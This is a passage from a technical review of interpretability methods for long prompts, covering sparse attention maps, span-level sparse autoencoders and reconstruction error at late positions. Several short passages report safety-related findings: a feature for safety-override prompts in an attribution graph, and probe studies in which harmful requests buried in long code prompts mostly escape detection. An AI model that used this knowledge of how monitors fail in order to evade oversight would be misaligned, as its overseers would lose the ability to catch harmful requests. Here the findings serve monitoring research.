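The second test was a needle-in-a-haystack task with Gemma 3 1B at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links, and the path to the needle remained visible. But when Rosser and colleagues varied the amount of pruning, retrieval began to fail above 8,000 tokens for needles near the end of the text. They attribute this to the fixed k. A block near the end has many more earlier blocks to choose from than one near the beginning, so keeping the same number prunes a larger share of them. Letting k grow with position should help, but it would make the list larger.

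Rosser and colleagues also used Stream to trace the route of the needle's information in a text of 1,000 tokens. The model found the needle with k = 6 but not with k = 3, so they removed the links present at k = 3 from those at k = 6. The remaining links showed two routes from the needle to the output. This comparison can't establish which of the added links mattered, because all of them changed together. Rosser and colleagues say that they make no causal claims for Stream and that it does not cover the MLPs or the residual stream. A researcher would have to patch the links it finds to learn their effects.

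They describe the approach as the first framework designed to analyse contexts of a million tokens. The estimated memory use supports this, since the lists for all 272 heads would take about 1.1 GB at k = 32. But their longest experiments used 20,000 tokens, a fiftieth of that length, and their current code runs slower than they want. It is unknown whether k = 32 would be enough at a million tokens.

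### Training a model to use fewer links

Draye and colleagues retrain the model so that it uses fewer links between tokens. They add a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. A closed gate sets the pair's attention weight to exactly zero, and an open gate leaves it unchanged. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error near a target slightly above the original model's error. After training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its links and OLMo 7B used 0.44%.

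This makes attention much easier to explain. On the prompt about the opposite of *large*, more than forty heads in the original GPT-2 together accounted for 80% of the effect that the *large* features had on the answer *small*, compared with five heads in the retrained model. The queries of those five heads depended mainly on features for the quotation marks, and their keys on features for *opposite* and *large*, which explains why the heads attended to *large*. Finding which heads carried a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours, because a program can skip every link with a weight of zero.

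A preliminary test on longer texts compared two versions of Llama 3.2 1B trained with a window of 8,192 tokens, one with gates and one without. The gated model used about 0.4% of its links. Its accuracy was 91.9% on needle-in-a-haystack questions and 92.2% on retrieving a hidden passkey, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the ungated model. So sparse attention does not have to harm simple retrieval at this length.

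Even at a constant percentage, long prompts would have many links. At 8,192 tokens, 0.4% is about 16 links per token in each head. At 100,000 tokens, it would be 200 links per token in each head, or 20 million per head and 5.4 billion in the reference model. Storing them would take about 33 GB, which is manageable, but nobody could read them all.

The retrained model also works differently from the original, which is a more basic limitation. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, only 40% to 50% were the same. Individual links overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. An explanation of the sparse model may therefore be wrong about the original. The method is most useful to a developer who is willing to deploy the sparse version, and it would not help an auditor investigate a model already in use.

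### When a few links are enough

Stream and similar methods assume that a small share of the links accounts for most of attention's effect on the model's output. Research on faster inference tests this assumption on longer texts, because skipping links also saves time.

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li et al., 2025) tested six ways of skipping links on nine tasks with up to 128,000 tokens. When the model had to answer one question from one passage, removing 95% of the links reduced accuracy only a little. When it had to answer several questions about different facts, accuracy fell substantially with 80% to 90% removed. Some methods already did worse with half to two thirds removed on tasks that require combining scattered information or reading most of the text, such as finding the ten most common words in a list or naming the chapters of a story in which nobody buys anything.

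In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from 20 models. They calculated the scores of all links and kept only the highest, so that a poor search could not affect the outcome. On a set of hard tasks at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 72B stayed within 3 points of its normal score with only 2% of its links, while the 1.5B version fell from 60 to 38. Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models lost almost nothing at any size.

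These results don't show that 2% of the links can explain a model's answer, for two reasons. First, Joshi and colleagues removed links only while the model was writing its output, after it had read the whole prompt with full attention. By then, the representations of earlier tokens could already contain information from thousands of others, which the model could retrieve through a few links. Second, the models that did best also have other ways to move information. Most layers of Gemma 3 use local attention, and many layers of Qwen3.5 use linear attention, which carries earlier text forward in a summary of fixed size, so the links in the remaining layers show only part of how information reaches the answer.

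The small models' accuracy returned nearly to normal when Joshi and colleagues chose links partly at random, while still keeping only 2% of them. This suggests that many individually weak links matter together. A random sample can represent their combined effect, but a map of only the strongest links would miss it.

The two studies differ on whether removing links does less harm as texts get longer. Nawrot and colleagues found that when models kept 5% of their links, the relative loss in performance fell from about 33% at 16,000 tokens to 20% at 64,000. Joshi and colleagues saw no such improvement between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The studies used different tasks and removed links at different stages, so both could be right.

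A fixed k is too small on long prompts, even by the more favourable result. To keep the loss near 20%, the models in Nawrot and colleagues' study needed about 1,600 links per token at 16,000 tokens and 3,200 at 64,000. Stream with k = 32 and blocks of 32 tokens keeps 1,024 links per token at any length. The omitted attention is easy to measure at the last position, where the weights of all heads take up only 54 MB. If an important head has 60% of its attention outside the selected blocks, the map leaves out most of what that head attends to.

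## Features and graphs built over whole spans of text

When an answer depends a little on most parts of a long prompt, many weak features in a token-level graph probably represent nearly the same thing on different tokens. A few features that each describe a whole passage could replace them.

### Averaging a turn before encoding it

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trained SAEs on whole turns of a conversation, a turn being one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn of n tokens, a turn-averaged SAE takes the mean of the residual-stream vectors at one layer,

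x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and learns to minimise ‖x̄ − x̂‖², where x̂ is its reconstruction of x̄. The encoder and decoder are those of an ordinary SAE. A turn gets about 128 active features whether it has 20 tokens or 20,000, while a per-token SAE with the same setting gives about 128 for every token.

The language model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and the training texts came from a collection of a million real conversations. All the SAEs had 32,768 features. On activations averaged over a turn, the turn-averaged SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.097, where 0 is perfect. A per-token SAE had an error of 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on averages, presumably because an average mixes weak traces of far more than 128 token-level features. Researchers therefore can't just run an existing per-token SAE on averaged activations.

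Averages also avoid the difficulty of shuffling data from long training texts. In the reference model, an average takes 5,120 bytes per layer regardless of the text's length, so averages from a million texts of 100,000 tokens would take about 5 GB per layer and could be fully shuffled. The language model would still have to process all 100 billion tokens, which would take about 1,200 H100 hours.

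Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, which learns features of both single tokens and whole turns. All 32,768 features together reconstruct each token, and a second, equally weighted loss trains the first 16,384 to reconstruct the turn's average on their own. This pushes the first half towards features that hold for the whole turn and leaves the details of each token to the second half. The nested SAE's error on tokens was 0.167, barely worse than the per-token SAE's. But it still processes every token, so it doesn't reduce the work of encoding a long prompt.

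### Better on general traits, worse on details

In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant incorrectly answers 95. The strongest per-token features concern digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE has a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, which an auditor would want to know about.

Der and colleagues measured such differences on 2,000 turns kept out of training. They converted each SAE's output into one list of feature descriptions per turn. For the per-token and nested SAEs, they ranked features by either their summed or maximum strength over the turn.

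A language model, Sonnet 4.6, then judged the lists in two tests. In the identification test, it received one list and ten texts and had to pick the text that the list described. In the coverage test, it received two lists and a structured summary of the turn, and picked the list that described the turn more completely. The win rates below are averages over the four opposing lists.

| Feature list | Correct text identified | Average win rate on coverage |
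|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Per-token features are better for identification because they often refer to particular words or phrases in the text. Turn-averaged features are better for coverage, although their 87.9% win rate includes easy wins over the nested lists. They won 79.7% of comparisons against the per-token list ranked by maximum.

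The design of the coverage test also suits them. The summary has 24 fields, such as tone, audience and structure, and the instructions for writing it forbade quoting or paraphrasing the turn. A feature for a specific number or name could hardly match any field.

The size of the advantage depends on how one prompts the judge. Supplying the first words of Sonnet's reply, a common way to get answers in a fixed format, lowered the turn-averaged win rate from 83.1% to 49.1%, no better than chance. With Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the same technique raised the rate from 62.7% to 82.7%. Der and colleagues reasonably discarded the Sonnet judgments that looked random, but the win rates from the other three setups still differ by as much as 20 points.

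Turn-averaged features had a smaller advantage on a measure that didn't use a judge. This measure compared feature descriptions with the summary fields by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text). Turn-averaged features scored 0.663, and the two per-token lists scored 0.647 and 0.617. Here too, a language model had written the descriptions and the summaries.

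The per-token SAE may be just as good as the turn-averaged one for finding a particular trait. Der and colleagues had the model answer questions under instructions that encouraged or suppressed a trait, then ranked features by the ratio of their activity in the two sets of answers. For malicious behaviour, both SAEs had relevant features near the top of the ranking. For made-up facts, the highest-ranked turn-averaged feature was for declining to make predictions about uncertain events, which is nearly the opposite.

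### Graphs with spans as nodes

A span-level attribution graph has one node for each feature active on a span at a given layer. With 128 active features, L layers and S spans, it has up to 128 × L × S feature nodes, compared with 128 × L × T in a token-level graph. The edge from feature A on one span to feature B on another is

W(A → B) = (1/n_A) Σₜ a_{A,t} (d_A · gₜ)

- n_A is the number of tokens in A's span, and the sum runs over those tokens.
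- a_{A,t} is the strength of A at token t. A turn-averaged feature has the same strength throughout the span.
- d_A is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1.
- gₜ is the gradient at token t. It gives the effect of a change in the residual stream there on B's score before the threshold, averaged over B's span.

If a feature for one-sided terms has a strength of 4 on a paragraph, and d_A · gₜ averages 0.01 over the paragraph's tokens, the edge is 0.04.

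Treating all 100,000 tokens of the contract as one span, with SAEs at four layers, reduces the graph from 51.2 million candidate feature nodes to 512, so it needs at most 512 backward passes. But each pass still runs over every token, because gₜ has a separate value at each position. It also takes longer than a pass in a token-level graph, because the target is an average over the span and the gradient starts from all 100,000 positions. A full backward pass through the reference model takes about nine seconds, so 512 of them could take up to 75 minutes. The memory for each pass's gradients doesn't shrink either.

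A graph with a single span also can't show which clause mattered. Dividing the contract into 500 paragraphs of 200 tokens would fix this, but the graph would then have 256,000 nodes and about 12 billion possible links. At one second per backward pass, a complete graph would take three days to compute. A researcher would probably have to expand only the most influential nodes, as with token-level graphs.

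The factor 1/n_A keeps an edge from growing just because a span is long, but it distorts comparisons between spans of very different lengths. Suppose the contract is one span of 99,950 tokens and the question is another of 50. If a contract feature changes the target's score by 2 in total and a question feature changes it by 0.1, their edges are 0.00002 and 0.002. The question feature looks a hundred times as important, although its effect is a twentieth as large, and pruning could remove the contract altogether. Using spans of similar length or multiplying each edge by n_A avoids this.

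### What the graphs found in conversations

Der and colleagues built a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, nearly every link that the order of turns and layers allows. Pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges.

They then picked out a readable part of the graph by hand, working backwards from the output. A feature for repetitive text depended on one for prompts that try to override safety rules, which depended on features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The per-token version, which added up each feature's effects over a turn, led back to features for chemical names and JSON (a data format) and had no feature for adversarial prompts. The turn-averaged account is easier to believe, but one person selected it from one conversation.

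Another test used a prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The target paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For the question about multiplying two numbers, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, still below an equal share of 8.3%. The raw shares therefore would not have identified the right paragraph. Per-token features gave nearly the same results.

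To check the edges, Der and colleagues added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target's score. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, for 300 conversations and three types of SAE, or 36,000 interventions. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge almost every time. The size of the change matched the size of the edge less well, especially for turn-averaged features, and this agreement weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six.

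Der and colleagues attribute this decline to effects that build up over longer sequences and that a linear estimate leaves out. The test itself may also contribute, because changing every token has a larger total effect in a long turn than in a short one, while the edge weight is an average per token. Turns of unequal length would therefore weaken the correlation even if every gradient were accurate.

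On the same 300 conversations, nested SAEs had the highest completeness and the largest share of input-to-output paths that avoid error nodes, two measures of how much of the computation the features capture. Per-token SAEs came second and turn-averaged SAEs last. Turn-averaged SAEs should do worst, because everything that varies from token to token within a turn ends up in the errors. Both scores rose with conversation length, for reasons that are still unclear. Although nested SAEs gave the most complete graphs, their feature lists did badly on coverage.

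### Two documents of about 30,000 tokens

In principle, an average can cover any number of tokens. Der and colleagues tried this on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, treating each as a single span. They write that the better feature quality extends to turns 150 times the average training length. Their evidence is two documents they chose by hand from about 50.

The first is a financial text of 26,920 tokens. The turn-averaged features covered investment advice, company analysis, market strategy and macroeconomics, and the per-token features covered all of these except macroeconomics. The second is a 30,023-token research paper on drawing grass in 3D scenes. Only the turn-averaged list covered computer graphics, but it also included a feature for "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which is at best loosely related to the paper.

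These examples show that the SAE can give sensible topics at this length, but not how often it does. They also provide no evidence about edges at this length, since the intervention tests used conversations of at most six turns.

The type of text may matter as much as its length. The SAE used on these documents was trained only on assistant turns, and many of its labels describe a document as if it were an assistant's reply. In a separate test at layer 21, an SAE trained the same way had an error of 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both reduced the error on user turns to 0.101. Researchers studying contracts or code should probably include similar texts in the SAE's training data.

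### Losing a short passage in the average

Averaging over a long span makes it hard to find features that are active on only a single clause. If a feature has strength a on m of a span's n tokens and is inactive on the rest, its average strength is a × m/n. Suppose a feature for notice periods has a strength of 50 on the ten tokens of the clause that gives *sixty* days. Over the whole 100,000-token contract, its average strength is 50 × 10/100,000 = 0.005. It would almost certainly not be among the 128 active features, so the graph would have no node for it, and its effect on the answer would be included in the errors.

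A feature with a strength of 0.005 on every token would have the same average, so the average can't be used to tell whether a feature is strong in one clause or weak throughout the document.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) measured this kind of loss with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Their simplest probe scores each token along a single direction and averages the scores, which is the same as scoring the average activation. It missed 13.7% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, and 99.1% when such requests were placed among long stretches of code in prompts of up to about a million tokens. When the same kind of probe instead used the peak of a running average over nearby tokens, it missed only 1.7%, but false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. Averaging over the whole prompt had therefore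 hidden requests that were still detectable in the activations.

### Choosing the span length

Shorter spans preserve more of a brief signal but produce more features to read. The table gives both quantities for the notice clause in a 100,000-token contract, assuming the clause falls within one span.

| Span length | Strength of the notice feature in its span | Active features per layer, whole contract |
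|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50 | 12.8 million |
| 128 tokens | 3.9 | 100,000 |
| 512 tokens | 1.0 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.05 | 1,280 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.005 | 128 |

The lower end of this range looks promising. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens in a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. It sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and had a language model read ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain it. This was true of 34.8% of the chunk features and 17.2% of ordinary per-token features.

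The chunk features also depended less on particular words. One of them detected backtracking (changing a plan after an obstacle) in 66% of passages rewritten without telltale words such as *wait*, while two per-token SAEs detected it in under 5%. The test disadvantaged the per-token SAEs because the rewritten passages left out the words their features had responded to. On the original passages, the best detector of reasoning overall was a per-token SAE trained to keep some features similar between neighbouring tokens.

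For these tests, Wang and colleagues scored a document by its highest-scoring chunk instead of averaging the chunks. With this method, the notice clause in a long prompt would keep a strength of about 4 however much text surrounded it.

Another version predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. It was the best at matching passages that share few words, ranking the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best per-token SAE. However, this training objective rewards what neighbouring passages have in common, so it could discard the details that distinguish one clause from another.

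Wang and colleagues ran the language model on each chunk separately and restarted the position count each time, so these results may not carry over to the later parts of a contract. They also trained on all five chunk lengths together, so the results don't show which length is best.

Spans can follow the structure of the text instead of having a fixed length. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one step of a written solution as the span. A small language model reads the earlier steps and the current one and produces a sparse code, without averaging. A second model must then rebuild the text of the current step from the earlier steps and this code, so the code needs to contain only what the current step adds.

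A version based on Qwen2.5 0.5B predicted whether a step was correct with 78.6% accuracy on primary-school problems, compared with 74.4% for pooled per-token features. On harder problems it was less accurate than the pooled features, at 82.7% compared with 86.9%. Its features come from models trained to rebuild text, so they may not match how the original model represented the step.

The best unit may also depend on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces content in a conversation back to earlier turns and compares sentences with single words as sources. Sentences worked better with two of the three methods tested. With the third, using words required far more model runs than using sentences, which made words impractical at scale.

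*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gets a compact graph for a sentence without averaging, by keeping token-level features and tracing only selected tokens of the model's reasoning. On a long prompt, a researcher could use span features to choose a few paragraphs and then trace token-level features within them. A paragraph of 200 tokens has up to 102,400 active features at four layers, and the features of a clause that nearly vanish when averaged over the whole contract keep their full strength at the token level. This works only if the span features pick out the right paragraph, so the spans should be short.

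## How well short-context dictionaries reconstruct late positions

Feature graphs for a long prompt are reliable only if the dictionary still reproduces the model's activations at late positions, meaning those beyond the length of the texts the dictionary was trained on. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging, but the only direct test dates from 2024 and stops at 8,192 tokens.

### Three measures and what they miss

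The first measure is the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Averaging it over many texts, separately for each position, shows whether later tokens are harder to reproduce. To compare layers or models, researchers divide the error by the variation in the activations themselves, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing x̄.

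A low error means that the active features add up to roughly the right vector, but not that each feature stands for a concept. In an extreme case described by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a dictionary with unlimited features and only one active per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own feature, but those features would explain nothing.

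In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found a less extreme case in GPT-2. They trained the same SAE several times with different random seeds and ranked the features by how much worse the model predicted the next token without them. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

The second measure is L0, the number of active features, at each position. It is fixed in a TopK SAE but can change in a JumpReLU SAE. A rise at late positions could mean that the activations contain more information or that noise is pushing unrelated features over their thresholds, and L0 alone isn't enough to tell which.

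The third measure is the rise in the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This is closer to what matters, because it counts only errors that affect the model's predictions. But it also depends on the text and the model. *Llama Scope* reports that one of its SAEs raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model. The paper warns that the smaller rise may not mean the SAE fits the chat model better, since the chat task may be less sensitive to errors.

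On a long prompt, a reconstruction can also lose the information a researcher cares about while barely changing the average loss. In the contract, for example, the number *sixty* may affect only one word of an answer that comes almost 100,000 tokens later.

### Three results from 2024

*Llama Scope* (He et al.) reports the most direct test, on SAEs trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. The test used every document longer than 8,192 tokens in L-Eval, a benchmark of long documents, and cut each one to 8,192 tokens, which gave 166 documents and 1.3 million tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of each document, the average squared error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. L0 could change because these TopK SAEs use a threshold in place of the fixed k after training. According to the paper, the decline in reconstruction quality levels off at around 8,192 tokens,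 and a little further training on long texts should help.

The 12% increase is small, but length may not be its only cause. The training data came from SlimPajama, a large collection of web pages, books, code and papers, so the L-Eval documents differed from it in type as well as length. The type of text can matter a lot. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their *Gemma Scope* SAEs on different kinds of text, loss rose least on formulaic maths problems and most on multilingual parliamentary records. If the L-Eval documents are easy to reconstruct, the true effect of length could be larger than 12%.

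L0 seems sensitive to the test data too. When Delisle and Tan ran six of the *Llama Scope* SAEs on Wikipedia text in pieces of up to 128 tokens, L0 was between 29 and 35. That is much further from 50 than the 55 on long documents, although again both the text and its length had changed.

The 12% increase in error would probably have been slightly larger at a constant L0, because an SAE that can use 55 features should have a lower error than one limited to 50. However, part of the increase could come from late activations being larger overall, since the 12% is measured in raw squared error rather than FVU.

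Lieberum and colleagues plotted error by position within texts of 1,024 tokens, using SAEs with 131,000 features at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. In all three types of SAE, the error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. The curves then differ:

| What the SAE reconstructs | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens |
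| MLP output | peaks around the tenth token, then falls slightly |
| Residual stream | keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

They speculate that attention does more when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly handle local patterns such as short phrases. Other layers and dictionary sizes gave similar curves. They also measured the rise in loss by position. It may be smaller for the first few tokens, but the results were too noisy to be sure.

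The *Llama Scope* average over 1,024-token texts includes the easy tokens at the beginning, so any later window will look worse by comparison, even within the training length. This probably explains only a small part of the 12%. For example, if the error over the first 100 tokens were 30% below its later level, the average would be about 3% lower.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. But all their texts were 64 tokens long, so even their last tokens would fall near the start of a very long prompt.

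They also found features that track position. In each of their GPT-2 SAEs, the two features active on the most tokens were one that gets stronger towards the end of the text and one that gets stronger towards the beginning. At token 50,000, the first feature might still help to reproduce the activation, but a label such as "late in the text" would be misleading because the feature learned to separate token 10 from token 50.

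### Newer measurements

*AdaptiveK* (2025), which presents an SAE that uses more features for more complex text, reports that its reconstruction metrics vary by less than 5% between positions. It concludes that quality is stable at any position, but its texts are only 1,024 tokens long. Its cosine similarities, which measure how closely x̂ points in the same direction as x, range from 0.954 to 0.957. A reconstruction misses at least 1 − cos² of a vector's squared length, which here ranges from 8.4% to 9.0%, so the error could still vary by about 7% in relative terms.

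McDougall and colleagues do not plot reconstruction error by position for *Gemma Scope 2*, and Der and colleagues compared only topics in their two documents of about 30,000 tokens. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published measurements of reconstruction error by position beyond 8,192 tokens.

### How a few tokens distort the average

A researcher could easily run such a measurement today, but the usual summary figure might be badly misleading. In many models, a few tokens have massive activations, far larger than those of other tokens. These are often on the first token, where they help attention heads put their weight when no other token has useful information. Gao and colleagues found that the first token's residual vector in GPT-2 was more than ten times as long as the others at most layers. Their SAEs reconstructed it with unusually low normalised error, but replacing it with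 its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions.

Delisle and Tan show how massive activations affect the FVU. These activations nearly all point along one direction, the first principal component, which is the direction in which the activations vary most. If w is its share of the total variance, then

FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in all other directions)

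SAEs reproduce the first part almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The second part contains nearly everything a researcher wants to know about the text. Delisle and Tan call its FVU the content error. When w is close to 1, even a large content error barely affects the total.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the main direction's share of the variance, w, was about 99.9%. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction. If that missed share doubled to 66% at late positions, the total variance explained would fall only to 99.93%.

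The opposite mistake is also possible, because w changes with the length of the text. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features and k = 32, on 100,000 activations at each of three lengths:

| Text length in tokens | Variance along the main direction | Total FVU | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

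Total FVU increased fivefold, which looks like a dictionary failing on longer texts. But the content error actually fell slightly. (The longest texts consist of shorter ones joined together, so even this comparison changes more than length.)

A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose the massive activations in each text contribute as much variance as 900 ordinary tokens, however long the text is. Their share of the variance in a text of T tokens is then 900/(900 + T), which is 88% at 128 tokens, 64% at 512 and 31% at 2,049. I chose 900 to fit the first row, but it nearly fits the other two as well. At 100,000 tokens the share would be only 0.9%, so the total FVU would almost equal the content error. A dictionary that worked equally well at every length could therefore go from leaving 2.4% of the variance unexplained to leaving nearly 20%, just because the text got longer.

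The 2024 results are less vulnerable to this problem. The last 1,024 tokens of a document don't include the first token, and He and colleagues also left the special start and end tokens out of training. Delisle and Tan found that the content error of these SAEs was only 2% to 6% higher than the total error. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length, which has a similar effect. Lieberum and colleagues exclude special tokens, but near the middle of Gemma 2 9B, where they measured their curves, the content error was still 56% higher than the total. For *Gemma Scope 2*, it was typically about twice the total.

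The problem can be much worse for dictionaries trained without massive activations. *Qwen-Scope* filters out extremely large activations during training. Delisle and Tan tested one of its early-layer SAEs on all tokens and measured an FVU of 1.02, which is worse than guessing the mean. After they removed the largest 0.8% of activations, the FVU was 0.24. In a 128-token text, 0.8% is about one token.

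Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing so reduces the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%. It is safer to find the main direction once, remove it from both x and x̂, and report the content error at each position.

### From 8,192 tokens to 100,000

The *Llama Scope* curve appears to level off, so one possible assumption is that the error stays about 12% higher on much longer texts. The next table compares this assumption with two others that also give 12% at 8,192 tokens.

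| Growth of the error beyond 1,024 tokens | Increase at 8,192 | At 100,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off by 8,192 tokens | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Same increase with every doubling of length | 12% | 26% | 40% |
| Same increase with every additional token | 12% | 166% | about 1,700% |

The levelling is good evidence against the last row, since growth at a constant rate would be a straight line. It is much weaker evidence against the second row. Context length doubles three times between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, and the error would rise by 4 percentage points with each doubling. On such a curve, it would rise by only 0.8 points over the last 1,024 tokens, which would look flat in a plot and could easily be hidden by variation among the 166 documents.

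Neither of the outcomes in the first two rows would be disastrous. It would be more serious if a new effect appeared beyond 8,192 tokens. For example, Gemma 3's activations might change more abruptly past 32,000 tokens, the length of most of its training sequences. A smooth curve up to 8,192 tokens can't rule this out, and a curve for one model is weak evidence about another with a different mix of local and global attention.

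The average may also hide where the errors are. A 12% increase could mean that every token is slightly worse, or that 2% of tokens have seven times the error and the rest are unchanged. The first case would hardly matter for most purposes, but the second could make the dictionary useless on the tokens that matter most, such as names or numbers that refer back to something much earlier. Publishing the distribution of errors at each position, or at least the worst few percent, would help distinguish these cases.

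### Testing the same passage after more text

A better test would keep the passage the same and change only how much text comes before it. One version could work as follows:

1. Take 200 long documents and choose a passage of 512 tokens near the end of each.
2. Run the model on the passage with only the 512 tokens before it, so that the whole input fits within the dictionary's training length.
3. Repeat this with more of the document in front, for total lengths of 8,192, 32,000 and 100,000 tokens. All versions begin with the usual start token and have the same 512 tokens just before the passage.
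4. Measure only the 512 tokens of the passage, and compare each long version with the short version of the same passage.

Without the 512 tokens of context, the short version would have an unfair advantage, because the first tokens of any text are unusually easy to reconstruct. The researcher should also compute the mean activation and the main direction from the short versions and keep them fixed, so that all errors are measured on the same scale.

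Running all four versions of 200 passages through the reference model would take about 18 minutes on an H100 at half its peak speed. Because the test compares versions of the same passage, it could detect small changes. If the change in error varied between passages with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 200 passages would have a standard error of 0.7 points. The first two rows of the table above differ by 14 points at 100,000 tokens, which the test could easily detect.

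Researchers should repeat the test with unrelated text in front of the passage. If the error rises with both the unrelated text and the original document, the amount of preceding text is probably responsible. If it rises only with the original document, the model may represent information from earlier pages that the dictionary has no features for.

The same runs would show which features change. For each token, a researcher could count how many of the features active in the short version are still active in the long one. Some changes are correct, though. If page 2 of a contract defines *the Supplier* as a particular company, the features on *Supplier* should be different when page 2 is in the context. A change in features therefore needs interpretation, unlike a rise in content error, which always means that the dictionary fits the activations less well.

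To test whether the reconstruction preserves what a later answer needs, the researcher can check the answer itself instead of the average loss. In the contract, they would replace the activations on the notice clause with their reconstructions at one layer and see whether the model still answers *sixty*. Moving the clause from the beginning of the contract to token 90,000 would then test the dictionary at a late position. The question should stay at the same distance from the clause in both versions, so that a wrong answer can't come from the model having to attend further back.

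A much simpler check for *Llama Scope* would be to run the last 1,024 tokens of the 166 documents without the 7,168 tokens before them. This would take only a few seconds and give a first estimate of how much of the 12% comes from length and how much from the choice of documents.

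## Why activations change with position and possible remedies

If a dictionary reconstructs late positions less well, the right remedy depends on the cause. Allowing more active features per token helps if late activations contain more information than early ones. It does little if the dictionary lacks the right features because it was trained only on other kinds of text.

### More context to represent

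A token's activation can depend on the text before it, which is hundreds of pages at the end of a long contract and almost nothing in the first line. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) measured the effect of position in two language models by estimating the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. It estimated the dimension separately at different positions, each time using activations from many texts. The dimension rose steadily with position, but it hardly changed in an artificial signal with the same statistics at every position.

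Lubana and colleagues also tried to rebuild each token's activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, this captured up to 80% of the variance. Some of that would happen by chance, since 500 random directions capture about 22% of any vector of 2,304 numbers, the width of Gemma 2 2B. The rest is a real dependence on context, and its pattern changed with position. They therefore call the activations non-stationary, meaning that their statistics depend on where in the text they come from.

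Growth over the first few hundred tokens doesn't imply growth up to 100,000. Some early growth is inevitable because the first few tokens have so little context. In Lieberum and colleagues' results, the error curves for attention outputs are almost flat after 100 tokens.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives a rough measure of how long information lasts. After a feature has been active, later activations still point partly along its direction. This effect falls with distance d roughly as d^−0.32 in ordinary documents and d^−0.9 in texts assembled from sentences of different documents. By these curves, 14% of the effect at one token remains after 512 tokens in an ordinary document, and 0.4% in an assembled text. If the first curve continued to hold at 100,000 tokens, 2.5% would remain, and a late token could carry small remnants of many earlier features.

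At short lengths, these remnants hardly affect reconstruction. Adding a weighted copy of the previous token's features to an SAE's output reduced the error by less than 1%.

### When the feature budget is too small

Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs are badly suited to activations that become richer over a text. An SAE minimises a sum over tokens,

Σₜ (‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(zₜ))

where zₜ is the list of feature strengths at token t and R is the sparsity penalty. In Bayesian terms, this is the same as finding the most probable features given the activations, and the penalty expresses what one assumes about the features beforehand. Every token has its own penalty term of the same form, so the assumed probability is a product:

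P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

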